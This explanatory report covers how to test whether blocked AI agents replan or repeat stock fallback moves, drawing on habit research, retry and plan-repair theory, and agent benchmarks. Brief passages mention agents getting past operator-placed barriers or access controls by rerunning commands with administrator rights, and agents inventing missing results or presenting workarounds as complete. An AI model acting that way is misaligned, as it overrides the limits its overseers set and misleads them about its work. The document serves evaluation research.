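# How to tell whether a blocked AI agent is replanning or repeating stock moves

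## What the question is and what each answer predicts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to search files, run programs or fill in forms. Agents often meet obstacles, such as a tool error, a read-only folder or an expired login. Many still reach the goal by another route, and two different processes can produce that result. In adaptive replanning, the agent chooses a new method based on the cause of the obstacle, its remaining options and the goal. With a stereotyped repertoire, it goes through a fixed set of fallback moves (repeat the call, change the format, try another tool) until one happens to work. Psychologists faced much the same problem with rats that pressed levers for food, and much of the logic behind the tests for AI agents comes from that work.

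### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The model receives a prompt containing the task and a list of available tools. It then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the scaffold (or harness), the software around the model, runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final message.

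The model's only information about a failure is the text that the scaffold appends. That text includes the failed call, which can make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compared what small language models write before an attempt with what they write after the scaffold has recorded its failure. The models reproduced the failed call token for token in 19% of cases after the failure was recorded, compared with 0% before the attempt.

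How often an agent repeats calls also depends on how it plans. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash in two modes on two question-answering datasets. When the model planned one step at a time, it made at least one identical repeat call in 30–45% of task instances. When it planned the whole sequence ahead, the rate fell to 1.9% on one dataset and 5.9% on the other.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and the scaffold together as the system being tested. It distinguishes the trajectory, the complete record of calls and results in one run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Because model outputs vary, Anthropic runs each task several times.

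### Two agents and one failed export

Suppose an agent has to file a company's monthly sales report. It has a tool that queries the sales database, an export tool that turns the figures into a spreadsheet and saves it in the finance department's folder, and a tool that reads files, including logs. The finance department accepts either a spreadsheet or a plain-text table. The agent calls the export tool and gets the error "export failed (code 1)".

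The tool returns that message for every kind of failure. The agent sees this symptom but not the cause, which is that the server has lost the software component that writes spreadsheets. Plain-text exports still work.

A diagnosing agent repeats the call once, since some faults are momentary and repeating is the right response to them. When the call fails again, the agent opens the export log, finds the entry about the missing component and exports a plain-text table. The report arrives on this third attempt.

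A list-following agent also repeats the call once. Then it asks for a plain-text table, because it does that after any export fails twice. The report arrives on the third attempt.

Both agents made the same export calls in the same order, with the same outcome. Their trajectories differ only in that one agent read the log, and even that is weak evidence of replanning, because reading the log may itself be a stock move. An agent can open a log after every failure and then do what it would have done anyway. It is replanning only if the contents of the log changed its next move. A single run cannot show this, since it contains only one version of the log.

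In a second case, the spreadsheet component works, but the export tool's login has expired. The error message is still "export failed (code 1)". The diagnosing agent finds the expired login in the log, renews it and exports the spreadsheet. The list-following agent asks for a plain-text table, which fails, and then moves to the next item on its list.

A single success is weak evidence that an agent is diagnosing the cause of a block. Suppose the stock moves overcome half of the causes a tester might plant, and a diagnosing agent overcomes all of them. One success on a randomly chosen cause then multiplies the odds in favour of diagnosis by 1/0.5, or two, and successes on five independently chosen causes multiply them by 32. But if the tester picks a cause that the stock moves always overcome, such as the missing component, no number of successes on that cause changes the odds.

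### The hypotheses as claims about dependence

Both hypotheses concern what the next move depends on. Write *m* for the next move, *s* for the symptom, *k* for the number of fallback moves the agent has already made, *e* for the evidence about the cause that it has obtained so far, *O* for the options left and *G* for the goal. Under a stereotyped repertoire,

P(*m* | *s*, *k*, *e*, *O*, *G*) = P(*m* | *s*, *k*).

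The symptom triggers the list, and *k* is the agent's position in it. If a tool disappears, the move that uses it fails or drops out, and the agent goes on to the next one. Under adaptive replanning, the equation does not hold. For the same symptom and *k*, the probabilities of the moves change with the evidence, the options and the goal, and they shift towards moves that serve the goal. The shift has to be towards those moves because an agent whose moves changed erratically with the cause would also break the equation.

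The cause appears in the formula only as *e*. Two causes that produce the same symptom look the same to the agent until it runs a probe, which is an action taken to find out why something failed, such as reading a log or checking a permission. Until then, even a perfect replanner should behave the same way under both.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a general definition of agency on the same idea: an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Similarly, an existing thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a device that cools, although its designers would have built a different one had they known. A stock repertoire resembles the thermostat. Training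 may have favoured fallback moves that work against common faults, so the list can suit its usual surroundings very well, but it was fitted to them during training, not during the run.

The two hypotheses are the ends of a scale. An agent might diagnose permission errors but blindly repeat any call that times out. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that research on human behaviour has long treated goal-directed and habitual control as a spectrum. A single action may draw on both kinds of control.

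Measurements on current agents fit this picture. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that an agent had solved at the command line and broke one assumption behind the solution, for instance by making a folder read-only, while keeping the instruction and the success test the same. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the problem in 78.5% of runs, compared with 55.3% for Grok-4.20, and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 47.1%.

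The comparison between the two models needs some caution, because a judge based on GPT-5.5 assigned these stages and the test set kept only obstacles that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once. Grok-4.20's revision rate of 47% could come from replanning on about half of the obstacles and never on the rest, or from replanning about half the time on each. The average would be the same in both cases, which is a reason to place an agent on the scale separately for each obstacle.

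### Predictions for each manipulation

Each hypothesis makes a prediction for each change that a tester can introduce.

| What the tester does | Stereotyped repertoire | Adaptive replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the block transient (it clears if the agent repeats the action) or permanent, with evidence of which | The same number of repeats in both cases | Repeats where waiting can help; stops early where it cannot |
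| Codes the moves over many runs and many blocks | The same few moves, in much the same order, whatever the block | Moves that differ between blocks, though perhaps very uniform within one block |
| Changes the cause and keeps the symptom | No change in the moves | No change before a probe; different moves after it |
| Changes the error message and keeps the cause | Moves follow the wording | Early moves may follow the wording; later ones converge on the same remedy once the agent finds the cause |
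| Disables the preferred tool or step | The next item on the list, whether or not it supplies what the goal needed | A functional equivalent: another tool or step that supplies what the goal needed |
| Changes the goal and keeps the block | The same moves, even where they no longer serve any purpose | Different moves, or none if the obstacle no longer matters |
| Plants an obstacle for which training is unlikely to have supplied a response | Familiar moves, which succeed only by luck | More probing, then means that suit the obstacle |
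| Removes automatic retries and other recovery rules from the scaffold | The fallback moves vanish if they came from the scaffold, and persist if they came from the model | The choices persist as long as the same information reaches the model |

Variety in an agent's responses is a poor guide to whether it is replanning unless the tester compares responses to different blocks. Random sampling can make an agent that follows a list of stock moves look inventive from run to run, and an agent that replans should apply the same remedy each time it finds the same cause.

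The predictions are about which move the agent makes, not whether it succeeds. An agent may find the expired login but be unable to renew it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Conversely, in *Hell or High Water* (2025), a benchmark in which functions suddenly become unavailable, leading models of the time could often identify the right function for the context but still failed to pursue an alternative after an outside failure. A tester therefore has to check separately that the agent can carry out the alternative when told about it.

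### Habit, goal-directed action and perseveration

The contrast between the hypotheses comes from research on habit. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. A habit links a stimulus to a response, so the situation triggers the act regardless of what the act now causes. Psychologists have a test for each of the two components of goal-directed action.

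Outcome devaluation lowers the value of an action's outcome. *Investigating habits* recounts an early experiment by Adams, who trained rats on a simple task, such as pressing a lever for food, and then made the food repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. He returned the rats to the task without giving them food, so they could not learn anything new from the result. Rats with moderate training responded less. After extended training, such actions can become habitual, and the animals keep responding despite the devaluation.

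Contingency degradation changes what the action causes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes one version, in which the animal starts to receive the food whether or not it presses the lever. An animal that tracks the effects of its actions then presses less. For the agent with the failed export, changing the goal corresponds to devaluation, and changing the cause of the failure roughly corresponds to changing the contingency, because it changes which actions lead to a filed report.

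These tests have been difficult to run on people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to induce habits through extended training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the other test, the degraded contingency test, fails to detect habit induction in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

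Weak devaluation is one likely reason that people in experiments appear to act out of habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that people in earlier studies who kept working for a food after eating their fill still wanted it. They replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 participants, apparent habits were much rarer, and those that remained were more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions.

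The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. If evidence of the new cause never enters the agent's prompt, the tester can't tell from unchanged behaviour how the agent would have used that evidence. The tester has to confirm in each run that the evidence entered the prompt.

A related idea is perseveration, which means continuing with a response after it has stopped being the right one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) traces its measurement to two classic procedures. In the Einstellung effect, which Luchins described in 1942, people stick to a method they have learned even though a simpler one would work. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule they must infer from "right" and "wrong" feedback, and the experimenter changes the rule without notice. The 2026 paper adapts the card test to agents by silently changing which tools work.

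A stereotyped repertoire is broader than perseveration. An agent that keeps repeating one failed call is perseverating. The list-following agent in the sales example drops each failed move promptly, so it would pass any test that only checked whether it switched.

A stock of learned moves does not by itself rule out replanning. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that combined habitual-looking responses into goal-directed sequences.

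"Habit" in an agent is best taken as a name for a pattern of dependence, with no claim that the agent shares a mechanism with rats or people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found none that ruled out simple extrapolation from training text as the explanation. They also point out that an advantage of machines is that a tester can copy them exactly. Identical copies of one agent can face the expired login and the missing component from the same starting point, which is impossible with rats.

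### Why the answer matters

People often cite a workaround as evidence that an agent pursues outcomes. This inference matters for AI safety. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for a system to use unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term goal. But a workaround supports the inference only if the agent fitted it to the obstacle, rather than repeating a stock move that happened to work.

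Existing measures do not always distinguish replanning from repeating stock moves. In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, and the tower collapses partway through. They take the agent's propensity to try again as a natural indication of goal-directedness, but a stock rule such as "after a failure, repeat" would produce the same behaviour. They acknowledge a similar weakness in a related measure, the number of times a model measures a block, because language models can fall into loops and the count cannot separate habitual from deliberate repetition.

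*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) scores agents for "adaptivity" after a tool failure. An agent earns the point if its written reasoning acknowledges the failure and its next action is a sensible alternative, "regardless of the issue encountered". The list-following agent could earn that point for its plain-text table as easily as the diagnosing agent. The score may be adequate for judging whether an agent copes with broken tools. To be evidence of replanning, it would also need to measure whether the agent's next action depends on the cause of the failure.

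The two answers also predict different behavior at the next obstacle. An agent that chooses its next step based on what blocked it may find a way past a barrier its operators have never tested, including one they put there on purpose. An agent that follows a list of stock moves should stop when the list runs out, but that does not make it safe. If the list includes "run the command again with administrator rights", the agent will get past some access controls without reasoning about what they protect.

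## When repeating the same action is the right response

Both agents in the sales example were right to start by repeating the failed export, because a second identical call is often the easiest way past a fault. Whether an agent retries too much depends on how likely the block is to clear and how much effort the other methods take. A standard for judging retries can be calculated from those quantities.

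### The switching rule

Suppose a block is transient with probability *p*. If it is transient, each retry clears it with probability *q*, regardless of earlier retries. If it is permanent, no retry works. A retry uses *c* units of a resource such as time or money. Switching to another method uses *C* units of the same resource and always succeeds.

A transient block survives *n* retries with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, while a permanent block always survives them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the block is transient after *n* failed retries is

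*p*ₙ = *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)],

and the next retry succeeds with probability *qp*ₙ. An agent that switches now pays *C*. An agent that retries once more, and switches if that fails, pays *c* + (1 − *qp*ₙ)*C* on average. The extra retry is worth making when

*qp*ₙ > *c*/*C*.

Comparing switching now with one more retry is enough, even if the agent could retry several times, because each failure makes a permanent block more likely and so lowers the chance that the next retry succeeds. Suppose that chance has dropped below *c*/*C* and the agent is considering five more retries. If the first four failed, the fifth would also have a chance below *c*/*C*, so the agent should switch instead of making it. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth, and so on back to the first.

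*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves the general result for a rule that compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. If the comparison, once it favours stopping, will keep favouring it whatever happens next, the rule is optimal when the number of steps is finite. The chapter extends this to unlimited steps under conditions that the retry problem meets. Its proofreading example has the same form. A proofreader should stop once the expected cost of missing the misprints that another reading would find is no more than the cost of that reading.

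Suppose *p* is the initial probability that retrying can work at all, and *q* = 0.5 is the chance that each retry succeeds if it can. If a retry takes 1 unit of effort and a switch takes 4, the agent should retry only when the chance of success is above 0.25. With *p* = 0.6, the first retry has a 0.30 chance of success and the second, if the first fails, has a 0.21 chance, so the agent should retry once and then switch. With *p* = 0.9, the chances for successive retries are 0.45, 0.41, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.18, so it should retry up to four times before switching.

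Retrying one time too few or too many makes little difference. With *p* = 0.9, the best policy is to stop after four retries, which gives an average loss of 2.71. Stopping after three gives 2.73 and stopping after five gives 2.76, while switching at once gives 4. One retry more or less than the optimum is therefore poor evidence of rigidity.

The rule fails if the chance of success can rise. Suppose a service is certain to recover on the third retry and not before. The first retry has no chance of working, so the one-step comparison favours switching immediately, which costs 4, even though three retries would cost only 3. Rate limits, where a service refuses further calls for a set period, are similar, and the sensible response is to wait before repeating the call. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents based on small language models that doubles the delay after each transient error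 and gives up immediately on errors it classes as unrecoverable.

### What should change the number of retries

The rule quantifies the earlier prediction that an adaptive agent's retries depend on whether the block is likely to last, unlike a stock routine's. The table uses the same costs as before, and the values of *p* are illustrative.

| Evidence about the block | *p* | Chance of success at each retry | Retries under the rule | Retries by a routine fixed at three |
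|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has been removed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |
| No clear evidence | 0.6 | 0.30, 0.21 | 1 | 3 |
| The tool is temporarily unavailable | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.35, 0.26, 0.18 | 4 | 3 |

A fixed number of retries may come from the scaffold rather than the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times. Agents can also respond wrongly to both permanent and temporary failures. In runs described in *When Tools Fail* (2026), one model carried on with later steps after a permanent failure, and another skipped a tool that a retry would have restored.

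If an agent's retry count changes when only the wording of the error message changes, the agent may be replanning or repeating stock moves. "Temporarily unavailable" and "removed" are both common phrases in software, so the agent could have a stock response to each. A better test is whether the retry count changes with evidence from outside the message. For example, an agent that has seen a tool recover from nine of its last ten outages has a reason to expect recovery that doesn't depend on the message's wording.

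The number of retries should also depend on the cost of switching. With *p* = 0.6, raising that cost from 4 to 8 increases the right number of retries from one to three. With *p* = 0.9, lowering it from 4 to 2 reduces the right number from four to none.

The calculation changes again if the agent can read a log that shows for certain whether the block is transient. The agent can then retry until a transient block clears, which takes two retries on average, or switch at once if the block is permanent. With *p* = 0.6, the expected effort, measured in retries, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 3.8 for the best policy without the log. Reading the log is therefore worthwhile if it takes less effort than one retry. If reading it takes almost no effort, even one retry before reading it is a small mistake.

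### Retries that can do harm

In the cases so far, a failed retry has wasted only time or money. But if an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice and the request times out, the payment may have gone through, and a retry could pay it twice.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that look the same after a timeout, even if the agent checks and finds no record of the action: the original request failed, it is still running, or it succeeded but the record does not show it yet. An unprotected retry creates a duplicate in the last two. The paper counts a retry as justified if the agent either has proof that the original request ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or reuses the request's idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice.

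The cost of a retry should include the risk of a duplicate. Suppose a retry itself costs 1, there is a 30% chance that the first payment went through, a double payment costs 10, and asking someone who can see the bank account costs 4. Each retry then costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. To be better than asking, a retry would need a probability of success above 4/4 = 1, which is impossible. Paying through a second bank would carry the same risk of a duplicate, so changing tools is no safer here than repeating the call.

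If the agent cannot tell whether its request took effect, no policy can guarantee both that the task gets done and that no duplicate occurs. *ADF-EA* (2026) shows this by comparing two histories that look identical to the agent, one in which the request failed and one in which it succeeded. The agent must retry to guarantee completion in the first history, but the same retry creates a duplicate in the second.

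Checking the state of the outside system before retrying an action often helps. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that software that enforces this check substantially reduced duplicates while task success stayed high. But *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that a check cannot establish whether a request will take effect while it is still in progress. Liu and colleagues report that in that paper's simulated services, when a request took effect late, GPT-5.6 Sol created duplicates in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of 432 repeats that reused the original key created a duplicate.

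The way an invalid key is described can affect whether a model reuses a valid one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. The study covered four software tasks, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

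The simplest way to test for replanning is to block an action that is harmless to repeat, such as reading a file. If repeating the action could do harm, the agent may retry less often to avoid duplicates, even if it expects the block to clear.

### Repairing, replanning or abandoning a plan

In a longer task, an agent also has to decide how much of its plan to keep. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice between repairing the damaged part of a plan, building a new plan from scratch, and abandoning the goal. Tewari uses "replanning" only for building a new plan. For the tests in this report, adaptive replanning also includes a small repair suited to the cause of the block.

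The main variable is the depth of the damage, *d*: the share of the plan's *N* actions that are broken or depend on a broken action. The three options are worth:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*_R(*d*) − σ*N*δ_R(*d*)
- Replan: *V* − *c*_P − σ*N*δ_P
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(*d*) is the quality lost by patching the old one. Carrying out a repair costs *c*_R(*d*), and replanning costs *c*_P. The δ terms measure how much each option changes the plan, per action. The "stability price" σ is the penalty for each unit of change, included because people may have approved the old plan or other agents may rely on it. *W* is the value of the best outside option, such as handing the task to a person.

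Tewari assumes that the effort a repair takes, the quality the plan loses and the amount of the plan that changes all start at zero and rise with the depth of the damage. A repair never changes the plan more than replanning does, and repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than starting again.

Under these assumptions, the first proposition gives a threshold depth for cases where a new plan is worth at least as much as the outside option. The agent should repair below that depth and replan above it, unless the stability price σ is high enough to make repair better at every depth. If a new plan is worth less than the outside option, the agent should repair while that is worthwhile and otherwise abandon the goal. With Tewari's illustrative figures for a 30-action plan, the threshold is about 0.32 when σ is 0 and 0.65 when σ is 0.25.

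The same block may justify a new plan in one task and a small repair in another, depending on how the plan's actions depend on each other. If one action chosen at random breaks, it affects 1 + *R*/*N* actions on average, including itself, where *N* is the number of actions in the plan and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, the average is 5.5 actions. It is 3 for two independent chains of five and 1 for ten unrelated actions.

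The remaining propositions show why some behaviour that looks rigid may be sensible:

- Someone may reasonably keep a worse, repaired plan if others rely on it. But as the cost of planning approaches zero, an agent that puts no price on changing its plan should replan after almost every disturbance. It would then look the same as an agent with a fixed habit of starting again.
- When disruptions recur and revisions are costly, the best policy is sometimes to continue with a plan that the agent would not choose afresh. Tewari also assumes that repeated repairs make a plan harder to maintain, so that rebuilding may eventually become worthwhile.
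- Diagnosis has value only if its result could change the decision. An agent that skips the log may be acting sensibly if every likely cause calls for the same remedy, so a tester can hold an unread log against it only where the remedies differ, as they do in the sales example.

The theory sets a standard for good decisions. Tewari's numerical checks confirm the algebra, but he did not test the theory on agents. The model also overstates the damage from a broken action when a substitute is available, because the steps that depended on that action may still be valid.

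*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experimental comparison, in which travel itineraries were disrupted by making flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. With one disruption, full replanning using Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 97.0% of 500 cases, and a repair program that used no language model succeeded in 96.8%. But successful replanning changed an average of 6.6 parts of the itinerary, compared with one for repair. In 200 cases with several disruptions at once, replanning with Gemini succeeded in 93.0% and repair in 89.0%, while replanning with two other models did worse than repair. These results are consistent with a threshold that depends on the damage and the quality of the planner, but they do not establish one, because the methods also differed in their feedback and budgets, and Tewari fitted none of the model's parameters to the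 results.

Repair can also damage something that already works. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly check and revise an answer. Let *b* be the probability that the current answer is correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and β the chance that it spoils a correct one. One more revision changes the probability of a correct answer by (1 − *b*)α − *b*β, so the system should stop once *b* reaches α/(α + β).

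In a test on school mathematics problems, using a small model with a mismatched repair prompt, five compulsory revisions reduced the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. A stopping rule that estimates *b* from repeated checks achieved 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no revisions. Under favourable conditions, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. The stopping rule depends on a checker that can tell good answers from bad. With one checker that barely could, the rule's accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without revision.

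### When to stop and report

If no other method can reach the goal, the agent should stop once further retries are no longer worthwhile, and say what failed. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, applies this standard to cases where a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists. The agent passes if it reports the failure and says that it cannot complete the task or produce a reliable result. It fails if it invents the missing information, or if it works around the failure with other tools and presents the result as complete.

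Agents and planning systems do not always recognise when no revision can fix a plan. Yuan and colleagues included 125 itineraries of this kind in their tests of seven configurations. Four configurations correctly refused all 125, but the lowest-scoring one refused only 48%.

Testers need to examine a stop as closely as a retry. An agent that has run out of moves on a fixed list may end with the same message as an agent that has established that no route remains. A tester can tell them apart by restoring one workable route and giving the agent evidence of it. An adaptive agent should then take that route, while the list-following agent will still stop unless the route is on its list.

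## Building a task with a block in it

A tester can learn from an agent's response to a block only if they know which routes were open, where the block was and what the agent saw when it got there. *When Tools Fail* describes ToolMaze, a benchmark whose designers control all three. It has 270 simulated tools, such as weather lookups and flight bookings, and 400 base tasks that combine them. Each task has a fault-free version and four versions with different kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases.

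### Constructing the task step by step

The tester starts by choosing a task that the agent completes when every tool works. If an agent often fails to file the sales report even with a working export tool, its failures after the tool breaks are weak evidence of how it handles the block. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents handle false tool results, ran the faulty version of a task only after the same agent had solved the clean version. ToolMaze has no such filter. Without any fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the ToolMaze tasks and Qwen3.5-35B about 42%.

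The next step is to list every valid route to the goal. ToolMaze makes this possible by building each task backwards. A language model first assembles a chart of tool calls that shows which calls use the output of which others. ToolMaze then groups the tools that can replace one another and lists every path through the chart. After that, a language model writes the user's request in everyday language. Another model tries to reconstruct the chart from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two charts match.

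The tasks have four levels of route structure, with 100 tasks at each level.

| Level | Route structure | Average valid routes | Average length in steps | Right response to a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A single route | 1 | 5.3 | Stop and report |
| C2 | One step has a substitute | 2 | 5.8 | Switch to the substitute |
| C3 | One chain of tools can replace another | 2 | 6.7 | Switch to the other chain |
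| C4 | Several such choices in one task | 6 | 11.0 | Switch at each choice that fails |

The tester can list every route because the tools are fixed. But an agent with a command line may find a route the tester didn't think of, so the tester should read the successful runs and add any new routes to the list.

The block has to be on the route the agent takes. If the tester breaks the spreadsheet export and the agent exports plain text from the start, the agent never meets the block. A few unblocked runs will show which route the agent prefers, but it may choose differently next time. ToolMaze solves this by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first tool the agent calls from the group fails, and the others then work normally, so every agent that reaches the group meets a fault. This also means that the agent's second choice always works, so the stock move "try another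 tool" succeeds whatever caused the failure.

At least one route should stay open if the tester wants to know whether the agent can find it. It also helps to include some tasks with no open route, like ToolMaze's single-route tasks with a permanent fault. Without them, the tester can't distinguish an agent that always switches from one that switches because it has found a workable alternative.

The tester also has to fix what the blocked tool returns, so that differences between runs come from the agent. ToolMaze has one prepared response for each combination of task and fault, and every model receives the same one. The faults differ in two ways:

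- A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, while a permanent fault affects every call.
- An explicit fault returns an error message, while a silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative price or the weather in the wrong city. The designers required that common sense be enough to detect the error.

ToolMaze uses different error messages for transient and permanent faults, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Tool Permanently Removed", so an agent that handles both correctly may be responding only to the wording.

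After choosing the tasks, the tester needs fresh unblocked runs as a control, because the runs used to choose the tasks overstate how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent always solves half of the candidate tasks and solves the other half 50% of the time. If the tester keeps every task that the agent solves in one trial, two-thirds of the tasks kept will be ones it always solves, and it will succeed in only 83% of new unblocked runs. Comparing the blocked runs with the original runs, which all succeeded, would therefore show a fall of 17 points that the block did not cause. The control runs should have the same prompt, tools and step limit as the blocked runs. The step limit also has to leave room for a detour. ToolMaze, for example, allows 25 steps, and its longest route takes 15.

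Finally, the tester should check the state of the environment rather than rely on the agent's report. In one of the faults that He and colleagues planted, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent may then repeat the false report, and the tester can find the failure only by looking at the reservation record. The check also has to accept every valid route. In the sales example, a check that looked only for a spreadsheet would wrongly fail an agent that filed the plain-text table.

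### Measuring recovery and its cost

ToolMaze's recovery rate is the share of runs with a recovery among those that met the fault. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if run *i* met the fault and 0 if it did not, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the agent recovered. Then

recovery rate = Σ *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *e*ᵢ.

An agent can recover from a fault by retrying successfully if the fault is transient, switching to another route, or stopping when no route remains. The recovery still counts if the agent later fails the task because of an unrelated mistake.

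The recovery cost measures wasted tool calls. For a run that met the fault, let *c* be the number of calls from the first faulty response to the end of the run, *c*\* the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The cost of the run is

*C*ᵢ = 1 − *s* × *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*).

If four calls would have been enough, an agent that succeeds with five has a cost of 0.2, and one that succeeds with eight has a cost of 0.5. Any failure costs 1. The overall figure is

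recovery cost = (1/*N*) Σ *e*ᵢ*C*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of all runs, including those that never met the fault.

Averaging recovery cost over all runs can make an agent look efficient because some of its runs failed before reaching the fault. With one-step substitutes, an explicit transient fault and the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-397B has a recovery cost of 22.9% and GLM-5.1 has 28.5%. But the published recovery rates imply that only 60 of Qwen's 100 runs reached the fault, compared with 95 of GLM's. Averaged over those runs alone, the recovery cost is 38% for Qwen and 30% for GLM, which reverses their order. Testers who use this measure should average over only the runs that reached the fault.

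### What ToolMaze found

The table gives the average recovery rates of nine models with a failure-aware prompt, which warns the agent that tools may fail and tells it to stop if no approach can work.

| | Explicit fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The gap between 81% and 38% is weaker evidence about replanning than it looks. Repeating the call once clears every transient fault, so an agent that follows the stock rule "after an error, repeat once" would do very well on those faults without replanning.

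The 38% is an average over tasks that call for different responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 61% of explicit permanent faults when one tool could replace another, but from only 35% when it had to switch to a different chain of tools. On single-route tasks, where the right response was to stop, it recovered from 26%. GPT-5.5 recovered from 86% on single-route tasks and 5% where it needed another chain. GPT-5.5's pattern, which the average hides, could come from a general tendency to stop after a permanent error.

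An agent could do well on much of ToolMaze's explicit-fault test with a fixed routine of repeating the call, trying a tool with a similar description, and then stopping. High recovery on the benchmark therefore does not establish that an agent is replanning. The chain-replacement tasks are the most useful for detecting replanning, because swapping one tool for another is not enough to solve them.

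*When Tools Fail* also reports that the recovery rate improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than fault-free task success does. In straight-line fits to the results of six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale, fault-free task success rises by 17.85 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the recovery rate rises by 4.88 points.

The data do not support such a precise ratio. The six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size, and the paper gives no margin of error for the ratio. The two Qwen3.5 models come closest to a controlled comparison. With the standard prompt, the larger one, which has 11 times as many parameters, completed 42.0% of fault-free tasks, and the smaller completed 41.5%. Their average recovery rates were 29.6% and 29.5%. Most of the fitted trend must therefore come from differences between model families.

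The ratio is also hard to interpret because the recovery rate includes silent faults, on which most of the six models score near the bottom of the scale. This flattens the recovery rate's slope. The results show that a model that performs well on fault-free tasks can still recover poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest fault-free success rate with the standard prompt, but its success fell from 77% to 49% with an explicit transient fault, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 70% to 68%.

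### Checking that the agent can use the alternative

An agent that fails to switch may be unable to use the alternative. Everitt and colleagues developed a way to separate an agent's ability from its use of that ability. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the agent's average performance, *R*₀ is the performance of random choices, and *R*\* is the performance the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did not solve the task perfectly.

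They estimate *R*\* from subtasks. In one task, an agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. In a subtask, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors there and simulate 10,000 towers that an agent with those errors would build. If the real towers are shorter on average than the simulated ones, the agent has not made full use of its ability to measure.

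The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

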